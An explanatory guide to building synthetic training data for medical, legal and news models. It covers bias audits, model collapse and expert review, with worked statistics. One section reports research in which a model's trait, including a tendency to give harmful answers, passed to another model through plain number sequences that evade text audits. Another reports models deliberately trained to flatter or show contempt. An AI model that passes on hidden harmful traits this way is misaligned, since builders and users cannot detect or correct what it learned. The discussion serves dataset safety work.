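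The risk varies greatly by language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied 0.19% of English pages in a large web collection in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages in a companion collection that ends in 2024. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

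Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking web crawlers while state-controlled outlets mostly continued to allow them. A training set can therefore depend more on controlled media even if those outlets publish no more than before. A builder can detect this by counting how much text each publisher supplies in each language and repeating the count whenever the collection is updated.

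## Auditing for bias and for missing cases

Counting how much text each publisher supplies is a simple bias audit, a measurement of whether a data set misrepresents groups, places or viewpoints or treats them unequally. Counts can also reveal gaps in coverage, which is how far a data set includes the rare cases, groups and topics found in reality. A full audit has six steps:

1. Choose the groups and topics to count.
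2. Choose a reference that gives the share each should have, and write down the reasons for it.
3. Compare the counts with the reference.
4. Change only the group in otherwise identical items and compare the results.
5. Count combinations of groups, such as older women.
6. Correct the faults and repeat the audit.

### Choosing what to count and what to compare it with

The groups to count depend on what the trained model will do. For a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency, auditors need counts by age, sex, ethnicity and first language. For one that answers housing questions, they need counts of landlords, tenants and jurisdictions. The list of topics should come from a source other than the generator, such as a hospital's diagnosis codes or a court's list of case types, because a generator asked to write the list may well leave out the topics it seldom writes about.

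In medicine, the usual reference is prevalence, the share of each group that has a disease. National figures suit a general model, but a hospital may do better with figures from its own patients. Both sets of figures depend on who gets a diagnosis. If doctors mistake some women's heart attacks for anxiety, the records will understate women's share of heart attacks, and a data set that matches the records will understate it too.

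For law, the closest equivalent is the courts' caseload. Counts of filings by case type and place are a better guide than published judgments, which over-represent appeals and disputed points. A dataset built from exam questions, like the one behind Lawyer LLaMA, reflects what examiners choose to test. Even filings leave out the many disputes that people settle or abandon before going to court.

News has no natural proportion of viewpoints. In *Bias of AI-generated content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2024) reject an equal split as the reference for words about men and women, because an article on Argentina's men winning the 2022 World Cup should mention more men. They gave models headlines from *The New York Times* and Reuters and compared the articles the models wrote with the originals. This controls for the subject, but it treats the choices of two news organisations as correct. A builder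 who disagrees with those choices can write an editorial standard instead, such as quoting a tenant whenever an article quotes a landlord. Others can then dispute the standard openly.

A builder may also deliberately include rare diseases more often than they occur in reality. A disease that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear at all in a set of 6,000 cases, so it makes sense to set a minimum number of examples. The builder should document this choice, because a diagnostic model trained on that set could overestimate how common the disease is.

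### Comparing the counts

Suppose a builder generates 1,000 heart attack cases and 800 of the patients are men, when the real share is 60%. The uncertainty in the generated share is:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

95% confidence interval = 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.0126 ≈ 77.5% to 82.5%

The real share is far outside the interval, so chance can't explain the difference. The set over-represents men by about 20 percentage points. The relative error is larger for women, since the set has 200 of them and should have 400.

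With only 20 cases, 16 of them men, the share would still be 80%, but the interval, calculated with a method suited to small samples, would run from about 58% to 92% and include the real share. An audit can therefore miss a large skew in the rare topics where coverage matters most. To avoid this, the builder can generate a few hundred extra cases from the same prompts and use them only for measurement.

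The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't include any error in the real figure, and it applies only to the prompts used, because different wording could give a different share. Missing cases need to be checked as carefully as skewed shares. If none of the 1,000 cases describes a heart attack without chest pain, the generator's true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, but that is much lower than the rate among real patients.

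### Patients who fit the stereotype

The best-known audit of generated patients tested GPT-4 in 2023, so its results are dated, but later researchers have reused its design. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) requested 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 diagnoses, running each of ten prompts 100 times. They had calculated that 1,000 would be enough to detect a difference of 7 percentage points between a group's share of the generated patients and its real share.

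GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described, 966 were Black and 835 were female. Among the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose sex it stated, 97% were women, compared with about 66% in reality. For diseases that affect the sexes about equally, such as colon cancer, it described substantially more men than women.

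Krieger, Hameed and colleagues repeated the test on 15 heart and circulation conditions in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (2025). GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of them, by an average of 30 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o over-represented men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by an average of 17. Of the 1,000 heart attack patients GPT-4o generated, 92.7% were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

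GPT-4o's results show why an audit should compare counts within each diagnosis. If a builder pooled all 15 conditions, the excesses of men and women would partly cancel out, and the overall excess of men would be only about 9 points:

(11 × 19 − 4 × 17) ÷ 15 ≈ 9.4

The name of a disease alone can skew the sex of the patients a model generates, even when the prompt is worded neutrally. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients it generated, 98% were female, compared with about 64% of real patients. Of the 1,000 multiple sclerosis patients, 94% were female, compared with about 76% of real patients.

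The team then changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. They recorded the activations for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them at the end of the disease's name, in one middle layer. This did little at normal strength, but at double strength or more, every patient became male, and the text was about as fluent as before. Activations taken from "prostate cancer" had the same effect, and also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. Race was harder to change because the model stores it across more layers.

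This is good evidence about where the skew arises, but an awkward way to correct it. A set of sarcoidosis patients who are all men is no better than one that is 98% women, so the builder would have to alter only a chosen share of the cases. Stating the sex in the prompt is much easier.

### Changing only the group

A dataset can include the right number of people from each group and still treat the groups differently. For example, it could contain the right number of women with heart attacks but describe half of them as anxious. To find such differences, the builder makes two versions of an item that differ only in the patient's sex or ethnicity, generates text from each version many times, and compares the results.

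Zack and colleagues varied the patient's race and gender in 19 teaching cases and found that this affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of them. In a case of glandular fever, GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first for every White patient but for only 32 of 50 Hispanic men, and it often ranked gonorrhoea of the throat higher for these men. No group did worst in every case. GPT-4 was most likely to rate White men as exaggerating their pain, a bias that an audit looking only for expected prejudices would have missed.

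Krieger and colleagues swapped the sex in 50 real hospital notes. GPT-4o's accuracy changed significantly in 11, with worse results for women in eight and for men in three. Some of these differences were statistically significant but could hardly affect anyone's care. For coronary artery disease, for example, the correct diagnosis had an average rank of 3.06 for women and 3.03 for men. The largest difference was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, with average ranks of 9.11 for women and 6.23 for men. Part of that gap may be medically justified, since the condition is much more common in men.

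Results also vary between studies. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, and some of them found little or none. The builder therefore has to test the chosen generator on the intended task.

Synthetic health records are well suited to this test, because the builder controls every detail of the patient. For *Almost Clinical* (2026), a linguistic study of mental health records, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues invented 12,960 patients by combining every option on lists of ages, diagnoses, ethnicities and other details. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, each wrote four documents about every patient. Llama's documents contained 25 mentions of marijuana for White British patients and 1,189 for Afro-Caribbean patients. However, the study had two Afro-Caribbean groups, one of them for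 first-generation immigrants, and only one White British group. The average for each Afro-Caribbean group was therefore about 595, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Mistral's ratio was about 1.5 to 1.

A reviewer would probably not notice even Llama's bias by reading. Each group had 17,280 documents, so marijuana appeared in at most 3.4% of those about Afro-Caribbean patients. Someone who read 100 of them would find about three mentions, each plausible. An auditor should also count all the common words for the same thing. Llama used "cannabis" more than three times as often as "marijuana", but the paper doesn't break down the count for "cannabis" by ethnicity.

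Some differences between groups are medically necessary. Sharoff and colleagues found that the models sometimes recommended valproate, a mood stabiliser that can seriously harm an unborn child, for women of child-bearing age. A generator that prescribed it equally to men and women would pass a simple swap test and still be dangerous. Before the test, an expert should list the necessary differences so the audit can flag any that are missing, as well as differences that are unjustified.

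The method also applies to law. A builder could change a tenant's name from one common among White Americans to one common among Black Americans, keep the facts of the eviction the same, and compare the advice. Some characteristics are legally relevant, as in a discrimination claim, so a lawyer would have to list the cases where the advice should differ. All the measured results above come from medicine, so they can't show how large the differences in generated legal text would be.

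### Counting combinations

A dataset can have the right number of women and the right number of older patients but hardly any older women. The builder has to count the combinations to find such gaps.

The sarcoidosis cases by Zack and colleagues show how separate skews combine. Of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 generated, 966 were Black, 835 were female and 810 were both. If race and sex were independent, about 807 would be both (0.966 × 0.835 × 1,000), so the two separate skews account for nearly all of the overlap. By subtraction, only nine patients were neither Black nor female. A model trained on these cases would learn almost nothing about sarcoidosis in White, Asian or Hispanic men.

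Combinations quickly become too numerous to measure well. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations per diagnosis, so 1,000 cases spread evenly would provide about 42 for each. Across 18 diagnoses there are 432 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 22 would look significant by chance. Statistical corrections for multiple tests reduce these false alarms. A builder can also limit the audit to combinations that an expert considers medically or legally important.

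### How a correction can create implausible cases

Drawing the patient's details from real statistics and putting them in the prompt, as the NHS England team did for allergies, is more reliable than simply telling the generator to avoid bias. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it over-represented women and Black patients in every disease, whatever the real pattern. Telling it to consider the prevalence of the disease had little effect.

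The program has to draw each patient's details jointly from the statistics, though. If it draws sex and diagnosis separately, it will produce men with pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. If it assigns penicillin allergies at the national rate but doesn't pass them to the part of the pipeline that chooses treatments, some allergic patients will receive amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. This makes the medical content worse even though the allergy rate is correct.

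The 1,000 heart attack cases can reach a 60% share of men in several ways:

| Correction | Result | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 500 men | 300 men, 200 women | Loses half the data, possibly including rare cases |
| Add 333 women | 800 men, 533 women | The new cases may all resemble one another |
| Relabel 200 men as women | 600 men, 400 women | Details such as prostate trouble may remain |

Adding women is usually the best choice, provided the builder audits the new cases separately. Women tend to have heart attacks at an older age than men, so adding 333 women in their forties would correct the count by sex but skew the ages. Relabelling men as women, which looks like the easiest option, would leave those women with the ages, symptoms and medical histories that the generator typically gave men, even after a program removed the obvious contradictions.

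### Slant in generated news

For news, the size of the measured bias depends heavily on the measure. Fang and colleagues counted words associated with White, Black and Asian people in articles by seven models, all of them now old. In ChatGPT's articles, each group's share of these words differed from its share in the original article by an average of 23 percentage points, counting increases and decreases alike. On balance, the share for White people rose by 2.4 points, the share for Black people fell by 1.9, and the share for Asian people didn't change significantly. Most of the 23 points was therefore inconsistency rather than slant. Grover, an older model, was much more clearly slanted, with a net rise of 20 points for White people.

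Political slant is harder to count than words, so researchers often use a model to classify each article. But the classifier may be slanted too. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) reports consistent political bias in models trained to follow instructions, both when they wrote news and when they classified it. A builder should compare the classifier's labels with those given by people with different political views.

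A slant can also grow when each model trains on articles written by the previous one. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) began with 1,518 real American political articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on these articles and had it write the same number of new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the new articles, and so on for ten rounds. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first model's articles as right-leaning, and the share peaked at 67.6% in round six. Centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning ones must have almost disappeared. In one example, "undocumented immigrant" became "illegal immigrants" in the first round of generated text and stayed that way.

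The rightward direction probably reflects GPT-2 more than models in general, since other studies found that newer chatbots leaned left. The team also had GPT-2 always pick the most likely next words, which would tend to strengthen any leaning it already had. Even so, the experiment shows that a balanced starting set does not guarantee balanced output.

### Model collapse, and what keeping real data prevents

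Left-leaning articles vanished from that experiment in much the same way as rare cases vanish when repeated training on model output leads to model collapse. Even a generator with no preferences would lose rare cases by chance. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a rare disease, and each round produces 1,000 cases at exactly the rates in the previous round. The chance that the disease is missing from the first generated set is:

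0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Once the disease is missing from the data, the next model can't learn it, so it stays missing. The chance that it has disappeared after four rounds is about 69%. Real generators also overproduce common patterns, which speeds up the loss.

Other researchers reply that this result depends on throwing the real data away. If each round includes real cases, the disease can return after a round without it. Research reviewed in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) suggests that keeping enough human-written data prevents or reduces collapse. This is a strong reply to the gloomiest predictions, because few developers would discard all their real text. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper that gives conditions under which repeated training stays accurate, also constructs cases that collapse quickly even though the data accumulates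 from round to round.

Keeping real data may also do less for bias than for collapse. In an early version of their study, Wang and colleagues reported that two ways of retaining data reduced both problems. In a later version, they found that one of them, which they call preservation, worked when the first model trained on balanced articles but failed to stop the slant when it trained only on centrist ones. In the version published in December 2025, they conclude that bias can grow even after collapse is under control.

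Proskurina and colleagues tested whether bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on biographies drawn equally from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. They also measured the gap between the sexes in how well the model recognised people's professions. When each generated biography began with the opening words of a real one, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while performance on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By round five the gap was 19.4 and the knowledge score had dropped by ten points.

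The result was less clear with the second generation method, in which the model wrote from three sample biographies. The gap peaked at 18.8 in round two and then fell to 13.5, almost where it had started, yet the paper describes the effect as consistent. It also reports that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, kept improving. This is not very surprising, because the team measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model easily predicts its own writing. Perplexity is useful as a warning only when measured on real text that the model hasn't trained on.

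In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then trained fresh copies on the output over several rounds. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Training on documents strengthened a trait in only 12 of 270 runs, and small changes in the number of examples could reverse the result. Traits did grow reliably when the team kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers. A builder who starts each round from the original model therefore has less reason to worry that a bias will grow, but the bias may still persist.

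### When X-ray reports stop mentioning disease

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed medical experiment on collapse. In one part, the team trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained four more generations, each on the reports written by the previous one. The models saw the real X-rays throughout, and only the reports were synthetic.

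False reassurance, meaning a report of no acute findings when the X-ray showed serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and the share of critical findings that the reports mentioned fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of invented findings stayed near 20%. The models' main new failure was therefore omission, and a claim checker that looked only for unsupported statements would have found little change. By the last round, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique.

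Counting distinct words can miss this kind of loss. When the team repeated the process with eye clinic notes and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the vocabulary more than tripled, mostly because of irrelevant words, while terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% rarer. A coverage audit should count the diagnoses, drugs and findings that matter rather than rely on a general measure of variety.

The team also tested remedies, using GPT-2 to write radiology reports. It scored each final model by its vocabulary and by its perplexity on real reports, where lower is better. The starting perplexity was about 5.4.

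| Training text in each round | Vocabulary after four rounds | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 62 words | 211.5 |
| Synthetic reports, increasing to 25,000 | 84 words | 346.6 |
| 25% real, mixed at random | 43 words | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 93 words | 8.1 |

Real data greatly lowered perplexity, and most of the gain came from the first 25%. Raising the share of real data to 50% and 75% lowered it only to 6.8 and 6.2. Generating more synthetic reports made perplexity worse.

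The filter kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the more unusual real reports. It preserved 93 vocabulary words, compared with 43 for random mixing, but the original vocabulary was several thousand words, so even the filter lost more than 97% of it. Random mixing with real reports also preserved fewer words than using no real reports, which makes the vocabulary figures an unreliable basis for choosing a method. He et al. recommend at least 50–75% real data, but note that the right share may differ elsewhere.

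Losses on this scale are unlikely in ordinary practice. In the main experiments, every new generation trained entirely on synthetic text, and the language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The discharge summaries in another part of the study were poor from the start. Doctors had to rewrite 57% of the text even from a model trained on real summaries, and nearly 88% by the third and fourth generations.

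The paper's figures also disagree with one another:

| Measure | In the text | In a figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vocabulary for the remedy tests | 6,025 words | 3,611 words |
| Fall in the safety score | 70% | 55% |
| X-rays called normal at the start | 40.1% | 60% |

More seriously, the paper reports that the last model found a collapsed lung in 95% of X-rays and also labeled 95% of them normal. These figures can't both be true of the same reports. The counting program may have treated "no collapsed lung" as a finding. The direction of the main result is believable, since the missing diseases and repetitive reports support it, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

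### Traits that an audit of the text can't find

Every method so far can detect a bias only if it leaves some trace in the text that a person or program can count. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a bias can pass from one model to another without such a trace. They made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed everything except plain number sequences and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on what was left. That copy also came to favor owls much more than before. A tendency to give harmful answers passed through numbers in the same way.

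The likely reason is that two copies of one model respond to training in similar ways. When the second copy learns to imitate numbers generated by the first, its weights move towards those of the first, and it acquires other traits of the first copy too. The effect largely disappeared when the generator and the trained model came from different base models. Schrodi and colleagues later found that, even between copies, rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

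A generator can pass on bias through hidden patterns in numbers, but synthetic notes and news articles give bias more obvious routes, so the counts and swaps should come first. Even if an audit finds nothing wrong with the text, the trained model may still pick up the generator's traits. If the generator is known to have a serious fault, switching to one from a different model family is safer than filtering its output.

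## Review by experts: whom to ask, how much to sample, what agreement means

Some faults get past both source checks and bias audits, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators found hallucinations in 3.4% of 1,469 answers a model gave to clinicians in African primary care. One answer flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Another expanded "FGC" in a patient's notes to "female genital circumcision", when it stood for "fair general condition".

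Experts can also judge whether a treatment plan makes sense for the whole patient, or whether an omission matters. Doctors made such judgements when they rewrote most of the text in late-generation discharge summaries. A program can check whether a citation exists or a dose is in range, so running those checks first saves the expert's time.

### Whom to ask

The Nairobi errors suggest choosing reviewers who work where people will use the trained model. A Florida injury lawyer will probably know that the deadline for suing over a crash changed in 2023, but a New York tax lawyer may not. For news, the best reviewer may be an editor who has covered the subject.

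It is less clear how closely a doctor's specialty has to match the case. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made about model answers to health questions. Physicians disagreed no less often when they judged cases in their own specialty. But the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from their assigned cases, and two specialists can agree and both be wrong. Seniority probably matters more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists accepted wrong AI output more often than others.

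### How plausible text misleads experts

Experts are poor at recognising synthetic text by its style. The University of Florida and Nvidia built GatorTronGPT, a model trained partly on 82 billion words of clinical notes. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (2023), Peng, Yang and colleagues gave two physicians 30 paragraphs written by the model, mixed with 30 from real notes. One physician recognised nine of the synthetic paragraphs and the other recognised 13. Across all 60 paragraphs, they were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

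The two physicians also gave the synthetic and real paragraphs average scores of 7.00 and 6.97 out of 9 for clinical relevance and consistency. Yet they found that the model's texts "generally lack clinical logic". One published example listed fentanyl, a powerful opioid, as a treatment for varicose veins, and both physicians recognised it as synthetic. Both mistook another synthetic example for human writing, although it reported a small hiatal hernia and a moderate-sized one from a single test.

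The text was still useful despite its missing logic. Models trained on at least 5 billion words of it matched or beat a model trained on real notes at tasks such as finding drug names. A model can learn to find drug names from prescriptions that don't make sense, but it needs ones that do to learn to write treatment plans.

Doctors may also be willing to act on false text. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty emergency and trauma doctors at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5, half of which contained deliberately false claims. The doctors said they would act on what they read in 31 of 40 readings of accurate abstracts and 23 of 40 readings of false ones.

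Yesil writes that the doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. This slightly overstates the result, since the rates were 58% and 78%, but the sample was too small to rule out that the doctors couldn't tell the two apart at all. They scored true and false abstracts about equally for accuracy and structure, and they tended to say they would act on the ones they scored highly. The trial measured only what the doctors said they would do, and none of them treated a patient based on a false abstract.

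### Deference and fatigue

A reviewer who sees an AI system's answer may simply accept it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

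Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors with unaltered suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for doctors whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the six cases. If the whole gap came from those three, accuracy on them was about 29 percentage points lower.

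A dataset reviewer can be in much the same position as these doctors, though they were diagnosing patients. A synthetic message may arrive with the label "urgent", or a legal answer with a claim checker's approval. The reviewer should record a judgement before seeing either. Adding the model's explanation is not a reliable remedy, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The paper also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which is a good reason to put the relevant source passage next to each item.

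There is less evidence on fatigue. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* notes that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that emergency doctors used an AI tool less as their shifts went on, but using a tool less is different from missing errors. A builder can measure fatigue directly by planting known errors throughout each session and comparing how many the reviewer catches in the first and last hours.

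### Setting the task

Reviewers need a written standard that names the faults to look for. A general quality score is not enough, as the GatorTronGPT ratings showed. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients*, in which clinicians scored chatbot answers on several quality scales, likewise warns against reading its results as an estimate of hallucination risk. By contrast, the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* gives doctors seven categories of error, including omissions, contradictions and unsafe oversimplifications.

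The standard should also name the authoritative source that reviewers use to decide whether a statement is wrong. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, reviewers compared answers about heart failure with a named American guideline from 2022, and used other evidence only where the guideline did not cover the point. A legal reviewer would need the statute in force on the date given in the example, and a news reviewer would need the transcript or recording.

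Each error should have a severity grade, because a simple count gives a misspelt ward name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, but the average harm score was 0.57 on a scale that ran up to 7. Only three errors in the study reached 4, "potential for permanent harm", or higher.

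Two reviewers should then judge each item without seeing each other's answers, and a third should settle disagreements. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement for 3,600 medical questions, each with answers from five models. The physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and did so more often on questions they found difficult. Without that option, reviewers have to guess, and their guesses can't be distinguished from confident judgements in the data.

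The last step is to hide items with known errors among the rest and measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 35 of 50, their recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted is only fair, and it may make them more alert. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* describes a test with synthetic X-rays in which only 41% of radiologists noticed anything odd without a warning. With a warning, they identified the images with 75% accuracy, although the two figures measure different things.

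Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the generator's real ones. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which clinicians at a children's emergency department reviewed 58 drafts by a language model. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only six of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. A dataset builder who planted only unsupported additions would estimate the reviewers' recall at 82% and miss that it was 27% for abbreviations. The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a count of edits would have made the review look thorough. They were also treating patients at the time, and reviewers with no other duties might do better.

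### How many items to read

Suppose reviewers read 300 items, chosen at random from a set of 6,000, and find no errors. The set may still contain some. If a share *p* of the items is faulty and the reviewers notice every fault, then:

chance of finding no errors = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the builder can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The general shortcut is known as the rule of three:

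upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of items read

Reviewers don't notice every fault, however. If they catch 70% of errors, the limit rises:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (300 × 0.7) ≈ 1.4%

A set of 6,000 could therefore contain up to about 86 faulty items. If recall is 56%, the low end of the range from the 50 planted errors, the limit rises to 1.8%. The limit applies to the set as a whole, so all 86 items could repeat the same wrong deadline.

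At six minutes an item, one reviewer needs 30 hours to read 300 items, and two need 60. The second reviewer may help less than expected. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, and the upper limit on the error rate falls from 1.4% to 1.1%. If they miss the same errors, the limit stays at 1.4%.

Reviewers will usually find some faulty items. If they flag six in 300, the observed error rate is 2%. If they catch only 70% of faulty items, the corrected estimate is 2.9%, assuming all six are real errors.

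A random sample says very little about rare categories. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 notes give drug doses for children, where a mistake is especially dangerous. A sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If the reviewers find no errors in those six, the true rate among children's notes could still be as high as 39%, even with perfect reviewers. The rule of three doesn't work for such small samples, but the exact calculation is short:

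(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p ≈ 39%

A reviewer would need 12 hours to read all 120 notes, which would leave no sampling error. Reading every item also suits court rulings that a later court has overturned, or quotations that accuse a named person of a crime. Each larger category needs its own random sample.

The builder then has to weight the results. If 12 of the 120 children's notes are faulty, and three of 300 notes from the rest of the set, pooling the samples gives an error rate of 15 ÷ 420, or 3.6%. But children's notes make up only 2% of the set, so the overall rate is much lower:

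0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 1.2%

### What agreement does and doesn't measure

Two reviewers who rarely find errors will agree on most items by chance alone, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In this invented example, two reviewers each mark 21 of 300 items as faulty:

| | B: faulty | B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| A: fine | 9 | 270 | 279 |
| Total | 21 | 279 | 300 |

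observed agreement = (12 + 270) ÷ 300 = 0.94

agreement expected by chance = 0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 0.87

kappa = (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

The two reviewers agree on 94% of the items, but they agree on only 12 of the 30 that at least one of them marked as faulty. A third reviewer would need less than two hours to settle the other 18.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Reviewer B flagged 12 of the 21 items that A flagged, so if all 30 flagged items are truly faulty and the reviewers miss errors independently, B probably catches about 57% of errors. B flagged 21 items in all, which puts the total at about 37 errors, about seven of which neither reviewer found.

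Published agreement on model output varies with the question.

| Study | What reviewers judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* | Whether a model's warning about a prescription was a hallucination | 0.86 and 0.81 for two versions of the system |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) | Whether an answer met written criteria | 0.81 on average |
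| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer to a medical question was correct | 0.61 on average |

These values aren't strictly comparable, partly because *An evidence-traceable benchmark* compared each physician with a reference based on the others, while Philipp and colleagues compared physicians in pairs. Agreement also depended on the task, even within the same benchmark. For criteria about how an answer applied its evidence, individual physicians' kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

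All of these figures come from medicine. Lawyers might easily agree on whether a case is still good law but agree much less on whether it supports a proposition. Anyone building a legal or news data set should therefore measure agreement between reviewers on a small batch before relying on them.

Agreement can be low even when every reviewer is careful. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives examples of borderline answers that seem broadly plausible but don't specify when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug.

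Builders can prevent some of these disputes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding the patient's age or the date of a crash may therefore help more than replacing a reviewer. But these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling them won't settle every dispute.

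High agreement can be more misleading than low agreement, because it may come from a shared blind spot. If both reviewers trained when aspirin was an accepted way to prevent stroke in atrial fibrillation, both may approve every note that recommends it. Their kappa would then be excellent, but the estimate of missed errors would be too low, because it depends on reviewers missing errors independently. In the GatorTronGPT study, for example, Peng and colleagues rated the agreement between their two physicians as good or excellent, although the physicians had recognised barely a third of the synthetic paragraphs. Planted errors can reveal a blind spot if someone other than the reviewers chooses them. Using reviewers who trained at different times or in different places also helps.

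### Everything, a random sample, or only the flagged items

Which items to review depends on whether the builder wants to remove errors or measure them. The table compares three approaches for a set of 6,000 items with 120 errors. One reviewer spends six minutes on each item read and catches 70% of the errors in those items. In the last row, an automatic checker first flags 90% of the errors and 10% of the good items.

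| Items the expert reads | Hours | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 | 600 | 84 | 36 |
| Random 300 | 30 | 4 | 116 |
| The 696 flagged by the checker | 70 | 76 | 44 |

Reading everything removes the most errors and doesn't depend on a checker. It is the best choice for a few hundred examples, or for a small category where one mistake could kill someone. Reading 6,000 items would take one person 15 full working weeks, and the reviewer would be unlikely to still be catching 70% of errors at the end.

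Reviewing a random sample is the only cheap way to estimate the error rate of the whole set, though it removes almost none of the faulty items. It can also expose serious problems early. If 60 of the first 300 items reviewed are faulty, the builder should fix the prompt or the sources before paying for more review.

Sending only flagged items to the expert removes nearly as many errors as having the expert read everything, in about an eighth of the time. But the builder learns nothing about the errors the checker missed, including how many there are (12 in this example). If the checker accepts every outdated guideline, the expert will never see one. The checker also raises five or six false alarms for every real error, so the expert may start approving flagged items without reading them carefully.

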